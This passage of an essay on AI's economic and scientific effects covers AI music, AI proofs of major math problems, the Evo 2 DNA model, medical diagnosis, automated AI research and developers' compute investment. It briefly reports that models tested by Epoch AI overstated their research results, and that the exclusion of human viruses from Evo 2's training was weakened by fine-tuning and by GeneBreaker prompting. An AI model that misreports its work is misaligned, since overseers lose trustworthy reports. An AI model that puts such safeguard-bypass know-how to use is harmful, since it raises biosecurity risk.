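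Deezer holds the number down by leaving AI songs out of its recommendations and playlists. The comparison with uploads is also a little unfair, because people mostly listen to older songs, and most new human songs get few streams too. Deezer's software can also miss some AI songs (Michigan Public, 2025). On Spotify, AI bands have drawn millions of streams without listeners being told how the music was made, though that is a tiny share of Spotify's total. But Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, looked for a new musical scene behind the uploads and found mostly spam.

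AI makes songs cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give people more time to listen. If the number of songs rises tenfold and total listening time stays the same, the average song gets a tenth of the plays. Most subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so the extra songs bring in little new money and mainly compete for the same royalties. Listeners gain only if they find something they like better, or something nobody would otherwise have made for them, such as a song for a grandmother's birthday.

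Much of the content that companies want doesn't need an audience, so it need not follow the same course as AI music. A program that matches invoices to payments is useful even if only one accountant uses it, and it stays useful when other companies have their own. The same is true of a summary of a long contract or a set of software tests. The gain from this content is the work it saves, and demand for it can keep growing as the price falls.

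Human attention still limits this kind of content because someone has to review it. An office that produces ten times as many reports doesn't have ten times as many hours to read them. The limit is less strict for software than for documents, since automated tests catch many errors. But tests only catch errors that somebody thought to test for, and Faros AI's figures suggest that reviewers are already struggling to keep up.

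### Sameness and displacement

One objection is that AI makes content more alike. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral likewise found that people who worked with AI made more similar ads.

The loss of variety depends partly on how people use AI. Ju and Aral found no loss among people who gave the agent specific suggestions and instructions, and a greater loss among those who delegated more of the work. However, people chose how to work with the agent, so those who gave specific instructions may have had more ideas to begin with. Training on more varied text could also help, although developers would have to keep the models' own increasingly similar output from crowding it out.

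Sameness may be an advantage in a company's internal documents, because a reader can find the payment terms faster if every contract puts them in the same place. Sameness is a much bigger problem in fiction, music and journalism.

The other objection is that AI takes work from the people who make content now. A study by CISAC, which represents authors' and composers' societies, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. CISAC's members have an interest in a high figure, and AI music's small share of streams suggests that listeners have not moved to it on that scale. But streaming figures leave out music for adverts, games and hotel lobbies, where buyers often just need something suitable and may accept a cheap AI track. Ju and Aral also cite evidence from an online marketplace that demand for freelance knowledge work has already fallen.

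Defenders of AI point out that less skilled workers gained the most in several of the experiments, so AI could let more people do this work. That helps a junior designer who keeps their job, but it also makes an experienced designer's skill less scarce.

Displacing freelancers also makes the overall gains smaller than the clients' savings. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth $600 on average. If a client has AI do one for $20, the client saves $580 and the freelancer loses $600. Society gains only if the freelancer does other useful work with the time.

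Some customers may prefer to keep paying for work made by people. In Deezer's survey, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out music made entirely by AI. Deezer plans to let them do so before the end of 2026, using its own software to identify the songs.

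## Expected gains in scientific discovery and AI research

AI developers make their boldest forecasts about science. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and thought such a model might exist as early as 2026. He hoped these models would help prevent nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan.

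Amodei bases his tenfold speed-up on the view that a small number of discoveries, such as cheap genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most progress in biology. He also thinks a few very good researchers make a surprisingly large share of these discoveries. Biologists noticed CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but some 25 years passed before anyone realised it could edit genes. With more talent in the field, someone might have realised sooner. Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up, because cells still need time to grow and trials need time to show whether patients recover.

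In October 2025, Sam Altman announced OpenAI's internal goals of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet them.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because the model would have far less text to learn from than today's models.

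### The Navier–Stokes proof

So far, these forecasts look most realistic in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the equations that engineers use to design aircraft and forecast the weather:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

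- u is the fluid's velocity at each point, and the left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves along.
- −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
- ν∇²u is the effect of viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out differences in speed.
- f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.
- ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid keeps its volume.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Versions A and B of the official problem require a proof that the flow stays smooth forever when no outside force acts on it. Versions C and D require an example in which it breaks down, and allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) established C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex forms that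 spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin.

The speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite because the vortex also shrinks. If its volume falls to an eighth while its speed doubles, its energy halves. The hard part was keeping the outside force smooth. That force is whatever remains after acceleration, pressure and viscosity cancel, and all three grow enormously near the blow-up, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

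Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the strategy over several years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes it as an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and together they produce a blow-up. But the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough. It was rough in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's results, so they did not meet the prize conditions.

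OpenAI started its agents on 1 September, using a new internal model it was still training. It split them into groups, gave each group a different version of the problem, and let them run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It also set them easier problems, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations with no outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

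A group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after starting. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, put the cost of computation at several million dollars. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* gives OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million.

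Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced results he had obtained with fellow mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. With a lot of help from AI models, they had extended Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme to smooth forces for the Euler equations, and they had a computer-checked proof by 22 August. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and took up the same method. He had also been putting his drafts into Codex, and says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them.

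OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort, but denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before publication. It said at first it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. KDnuggets, a data science site, reports that OpenAI later ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one.

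The similarity doesn't show that hints from Buckmaster's drafts reached the model, because the strategy was already in published papers that the agents could read. Buckmaster was suspicious because hardly anyone else was using the strategy. If hints from his drafts did reach the model, the proof would still be impressive, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can discover alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If scientists decide they can't, the companies will lose some of their expected customers.

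In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result, a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. Tao (2026) announced it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, along with a human-readable proof for the Euler equations that the pair wrote with Matei Coiculescu. AI contributed heavily to both proofs.

### Hundreds of other problems

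On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

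Lean guarantees that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had done this for the whole collection. Some of the most important statements are short enough to leave little doubt that they match. One concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver. Six weeks later, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

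djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the wave of results against history. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, 32 fell in six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four. Being mentioned often isn't the same as being important, but it is a fairer standard than a list chosen by an AI company.

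Most AI results also do not seem to be counterexamples, which need only one lucky construction. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

None of this has much immediate practical value. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed, so aircraft designers don't need to change their methods. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct application for any of the October results. They include a faster method for the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to be useful. Aaronson still expects practical benefits once people understand the new ideas, as has often happened in mathematics.

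### What produced the mathematical results

OpenAI hasn't published enough to show exactly how much its proofs depended on more data, longer context or faster output, but its figures allow a rough estimate of output speed. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion output tokens, or about 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. That averages 41 tokens per second per agent over 88 hours, or 95 if all the agents ran only for the 38 hours after the Euler result. Paying customers get similar speeds from ordinary models.

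A single agent would have needed 76 years to write about 130 billion tokens at 54 tokens per second, and five and a half years even at 750 tokens per second. OpenAI finished in under four days because it ran thousands of agents at once.

Longer context can't have been decisive on its own either. Thirteen million tokens is more than the largest windows on the market hold, and no window could hold 130 billion. OpenAI dealt with this by letting agents message each other, which they did 2.7 million times, and by having Codex summarise each group's findings. Long windows may have helped individual agents follow long arguments, but OpenAI doesn't report how large the windows were.

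Parallel agents look less important after the October results than they did after the September proof. Most of the October results came from one agent and one prompt (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total per result was between $1,100 and $11,000, still less than a mathematician's salary for a month or two. The zeta function result didn't come from this standard procedure and probably took much more compute.

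During the September run, OpenAI also moved its agents to a version of the model that had been trained further, presumably because it was better. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the improvement came from more text and how much from reinforcement learning. The developers' accounts of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and Google first reached gold-medal scores, suggest that reinforcement learning mattered a great deal. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as crediting new reinforcement learning techniques, parallel reasoning and a curated collection of good solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers described a general reinforcement learning system that also helped to train a model for programming contests.

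Reinforcement learning needs reliable scores, which are unusually easy to get in mathematics. A final number is right or wrong, and Lean can check a whole proof without a human. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its 2024 system for olympiad problems, on millions of problems this way. For Navier–Stokes, though, the agents found the proof before anyone put it into Lean. Lean mainly helped by letting people trust a machine-made proof within a day, when experts might otherwise have spent months looking for a mistake. Most other sciences have no comparable way to check results.

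Human ideas were still essential. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected mathematicians' comments on the October release. One mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognised a favourite trick of his in two very different proofs by OpenAI's model. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. This is good evidence that broad training data is useful, since a model can only apply a trick from one field in another if it has learned both fields or can look them up.

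### Biology, where data and context grew together

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. It is trained much like a language model, but it predicts which of DNA's four chemical letters comes next instead of the next token. Garyk Brixi and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025). The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It can process a million letters at once.

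Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 mostly on stretches of 8,192 DNA letters, then extended the context window in stages. They replaced most of the attention layers, which need a lot of computation for long inputs, with layers that need less.

Evo 2 can predict whether a mutation is harmful without having seen any medical records. The prediction comes from comparing the probabilities the model gives to a stretch of DNA with and without the mutation. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so they are rare in the training data, and a mutation that makes the sequence much less probable is probably harmful. On mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 separated harmless from potentially harmful ones with over 90% accuracy. Some specialised models do better on single-letter changes in the protein-coding parts of genes, but Evo 2 has the advantage in the rest of the genome and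 on changes that insert or delete letters.

A long window should help because DNA that switches a gene on can lie hundreds of thousands of letters away from it. But the team's worked example for BRCA1 uses only 8,192 letters around each mutation, and even a million letters covers only about 0.03% of the human genome. The results strongly support using more biological data, but so far they give weaker support for the very long window.

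Evo 2 can also write DNA. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues took Evo models, trained them further on related viruses, and used them to design viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The same ability could be dangerous with viruses that infect people, so Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. As intended, the released model predicted these viruses' DNA poorly and couldn't write convincing versions of it.

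Later tests showed that the safeguard was fairly easy to weaken. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues further trained the smaller version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen, and gained a limited ability to recognise mutations that help the coronavirus evade immunity. *GeneBreaker* (2025) got Evo 2 to produce sequences closely resembling known human viruses in up to 60% of attempts, without further training. Neither team made a working virus, and sequences that resemble known ones add little to what is already public. But the Arc Institute has published the model's weights, so it can't withdraw the model if someone finds a more dangerous way to use it.

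### Diagnosis

Medicine offers a more immediate benefit than new biology, if models can help doctors use existing knowledge. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, starting with limited information, then asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis.

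| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study addresses two criticisms of an earlier version from June 2025. Physicians in that version were not allowed reference materials and got only about 20% of the journal's cases right. The earlier version also used only cases that the journal had published because they were unusual, so it didn't show how the system would do on ordinary ones. Physicians did better in the new study, which narrowed the gap between them and the system, but the gap remains large.

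The physicians still couldn't do some things they would do at work, such as calling a specialist. A simulated patient also answers every question clearly and can't get worse while waiting for a test. The study compares diagnoses, and a correct diagnosis helps only if there is a treatment and the patient gets it.

Part of MAI-DxO's performance comes from how Microsoft uses the underlying model. The 2025 version had a model play several doctors, one of whom proposed diagnoses while others chose tests, looked for mistakes or kept costs down. At about the same accuracy, this cut the cost of tests by roughly two thirds compared with using OpenAI's o3 directly. As with the mathematical agents, organising the work better produced some of the gains people might expect from a larger model.

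### What slows science down

Suppose a drug takes 12 years from idea to patient: four in the laboratory, seven in clinical trials and one with the regulator. If AI does the laboratory work ten times as fast, the drug arrives after 8.4 years. That would be a welcome gain, but far smaller than the tenfold acceleration in Amodei's forecast.

Amodei anticipated this objection, arguing that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so detecting a benefit takes thousands of patients. Drug companies and regulators moved much faster with the Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well. Medicine could also progress faster even if trials took as long as they do now. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients, so if AI picked candidates well enough to raise that to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many treatments.

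Early evidence supports only part of this. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is a much higher success rate than usual. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are small and the drugs came from older AI, but the results suggest that AI became good at designing safe molecules before it became good at working out what causes a disease.

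Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more output means more progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they point out that the number of papers published each year has grown about 500-fold since 1900, while most attempts to measure scientific progress find it steady or slowing. They compare AI to extra lanes on a road where traffic is waiting at a tollbooth. The tollbooth represents the time scientists need to read, check and absorb new work, and more papers add to the backlog.

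Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with each other 22% less. This is probably because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so it draws researchers towards established questions.

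Who uses AI must explain some of the difference in output, since ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably adopted it early. Most of the papers also used older, specialised tools, which can't work without a suitable dataset. A language model trained on text about every field may be less restricted, as Sauer's trick suggests. The October results in mathematics also covered most areas of the subject, but people had already posed all of those problems. The results therefore show that a model can answer existing questions, but they hardly test whether it can find new ones worth asking.

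The worry about understanding applies to mathematics too. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could hold back the field. Mathematicians value such problems mainly because attempts to solve them produce new methods. Once a machine has supplied an unreadable answer, they have less reason to look for one they can understand. Buckmaster called the first proof he got from a model the most horrendous he had ever read.

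But he and Alpöge kept working, and by November they had a readable proof of a stronger result about the Euler equations. This counts against Tao's fear, although the three authors may have been unusually motivated. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops where mathematicians can study the new proofs, and they will need many workshops to get through 372 problems and 722 papers. Aaronson mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding to AI models too.

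Tao also worries about secrecy. After the September announcement, he told his followers that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off an enormous AI effort to reach the result first. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Because AI models learn from published research, this secrecy would hurt developers too.

### AI research

Developers care most about AI research, because faster progress there could speed up everything else. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the reasoning in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. If better software acts like a larger research staff, then:

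(time for the next doubling) / (time for the last doubling) = 2^((1−r)/r)

If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so progress slows down even with AI doing all the work. Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, but the data are poor.

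The biggest uncertainty is whether researchers can make progress without more chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from leading AI companies' spending. Under one method, extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computation, but under another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter, they hardly could. If the second result is right, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

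AI does not yet do all the research at any lab. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt, a technology news site. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computation and investment in its organisation.

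Weeks later, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He has an interest in saying so, but his account and the October report's could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have to do a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. The October report also came before some of the models Kavukcuoglu was praising.

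*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most encouraging experimental evidence. It gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so the test measured judgement rather than coding. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best expert attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

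Learning more from each experiment eases the shortage of chips. A laboratory that learns as much from one experiment as it used to from 2.3 has, in effect, more than doubled its supply of chips for research. It would gain much less from an agent that only writes code faster, even one fast enough to fit several rounds of overnight experiments into a working day.

Epoch AI reported a much less encouraging result the same month in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found but the models had not seen, and gave each thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already had information about the human method.

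Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents completed all the engineering without help. The original researchers then judged the results as they would submitted papers, and rejected both. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the agents tested are already out of date.

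These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. In *TasteVal*, someone has already chosen a worthwhile problem, and the model has to find the quickest way to an answer. The models Epoch AI tested had to come up with an idea, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had to recognise whether they had found anything worth reporting. On present evidence, a laboratory can save a good deal of computation by letting a model choose its experiments, provided a person picks the problem and checks the conclusions.

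## How expected gains turn into investment

Developers must pay for chips long before they know what the resulting models will earn. The fifth step in the case for rapid scaling is that developers who scale can capture enough of the gains to cover the cost. For now, much of the money comes from investors, lenders and suppliers who expect that they will.

### From a forecast to a data centre

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes the process unusually easy to follow, because American companies must publish a prospectus before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances.

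The process starts with a forecast, based on past results, that more computation will produce better models. Anthropic tells investors that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

The forecast helps the company raise money. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May and $81.3 billion in its November listing, the largest in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares cost $83 in the offering and briefly traded high enough to value the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed the first day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, the company was worth at least 25 times its annualized revenue for the latest quarter, so buyers were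 paying mainly for expected future revenue.

Even the revenue figures that companies give investors can contain a forecast. A company that takes in $4 billion in one month may report a "run rate" of $48 billion, which assumes that the next eleven months will be as good. Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter, notes that Anthropic quoted a run rate of $14 billion when it raised money in February and more than $47 billion in May. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion.

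Once it has money and a forecast, a developer signs contracts for computing capacity. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that other companies can finance the data centres because Anthropic has promised to pay for using them. Banks that lend to the builders therefore depend on Anthropic's payments, which in turn depend on customers it may not have yet.

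When a data centre opens, the developer uses it to train new models and serve existing ones. Revenue from customers and the new models' better test results then help to justify the next forecast. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

Anthropic's commitments are far larger. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company has about $441 billion of contracts it can't cancel. Including contracts it could cancel and later leases, published totals range from $542 billion to about $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June. The $441 billion is about 40 times that amount. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice.

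OpenAI made a similar bet on fast inference. In January 2026, before it had sold any service on Cerebras chips, it agreed to take up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028, in a deal reported at more than $10 billion. At the current Ultrafast price, one agent writing continuously at 750 tokens per second would bring in about $2.8 million a year. About 1,200 such agents would bring in $10 billion over three years, which is a small number of agents for a company with hundreds of millions of users, although OpenAI also has other costs to cover.

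### How much the cloud companies are spending

Most of the money for data centres passes through a few very large companies. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a forecast for nine of them by TrendForce, a market research firm. TrendForce expects the nine together to spend $957 billion on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips, in 2026, 106% more than in 2025. The companies are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

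These forecasts keep rising. In early August, TrendForce expected spending of $886.7 billion in 2026, nearly 90% of it from the five American companies, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Its October estimate was $70 billion higher. TrendForce also raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%, which would take spending above $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

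More spending may not buy proportionately more computing. In late August, TrendForce estimated that memory chips would account for 47% of these companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, partly because memory prices have soared, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). If those shares still hold for the October totals, spending on memory will rise from about $450 billion to just over $1 trillion, while spending on everything else will fall slightly, from $507 billion to $480 billion. Some of the extra memory will hold the large KV caches that long contexts need, but much of the money may pay for higher prices.

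Companies spread the cost of a data centre over the years they expect to use it. Spread over five years, $957 billion comes to about $191 billion a year, before power and staff. Not all of that is for AI, since Amazon's spending includes warehouses, and all the cloud companies run ordinary websites and databases for customers. On the same basis, 2025's spending adds $93 billion a year and 2027's would add $300 billion, bringing the total to $584 billion a year.

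Anthropic's compute bill in the second quarter was $22 billion at an annual rate. Even several customers of that size wouldn't cover the write-offs, so the cloud companies must earn the rest from other cloud customers, advertising and their own AI products. They can draw on large existing profits until that revenue arrives.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter warn that even the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. They put these firms' capital expenditure at $380 billion in 2025 and about twice that in 2026, somewhat below TrendForce's figures. From the planned investment, they infer that the companies are preparing for a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This estimate reflects the companies' expectations, which could be wrong.

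### Why building too little can seem worse

Pichai told investors in July 2024 that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought the risk of moving too slowly was higher.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can make sense. A cloud company has to decide how much to build before it knows how much demand there will be:

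| | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Build a lot | Gain $120 billion | Lose $60 billion |
| Build a little | Lose $50 billion as customers move to rivals | Gain $10 billion |

Building a lot rather than a little leaves the company $70 billion worse off if demand is low and $170 billion better off if demand is high. Building a lot therefore has the higher expected value as long as the chance of high demand is above 29%, so an executive can choose it even if they think high demand is unlikely.

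A company gains less from building a lot if its rivals also build a lot. Suppose each company gains only $40 billion from high demand when they all build a lot. Building a lot is then worthwhile if the chance of high demand is above 44%. So all the companies could sensibly build a lot even if they think they will probably end up with too much capacity.

Buying too much compute is riskier for a laboratory with no other business. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought enough compute for a trillion dollars of annual revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs before. If it now overestimates them, it will have to pay for idle capacity, and missing some payments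 could put it in default on other agreements.

### What the laboratories earn

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. The company still reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses of any company. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though it involved no cash payment.

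Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million. Without the cost of paying staff in shares and certain donations, it made a profit of $1.6 billion. The third-quarter figures in the table come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 147% | 19% |
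| Third | $16.8 billion | 45% | 11% |

Growth of 45% in three months is much slower than before, though it would be extraordinary for almost any other company. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition, including from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again.

Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. In the second quarter alone, its total compute bill was more than twice that amount, so most of its computing must have gone into research and new models. Anthropic could make far more profit for a while by developing fewer new models, but its customers would have good reason to leave once a rival offered something better.

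OpenAI was still privately owned in the first half of 2026, so its figures come mostly from leaks and interviews. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, more than Anthropic's. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, according to CNBC, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 and expected revenue of more than $280 billion that year.

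Those plans depend on very fast growth. Fortune (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI missed some of its internal targets for revenue and users. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, replied that the company was meeting its objectives and saw a "vertical wall of demand".

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic spends about 94 pages of its prospectus warning investors about risks, including the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Mills, Anthropic also warns that its models' capabilities may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

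Anthropic says that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But a shareholder who invests $10,000 can lose no more than that, even if the company causes a trillion dollars of damage, and can make many times that amount if the company succeeds. The investment can therefore be attractive even if the expected harm to everyone else is greater than the expected profit.

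Safety measures can also reduce revenue directly. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies. For the first half of the year, that would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

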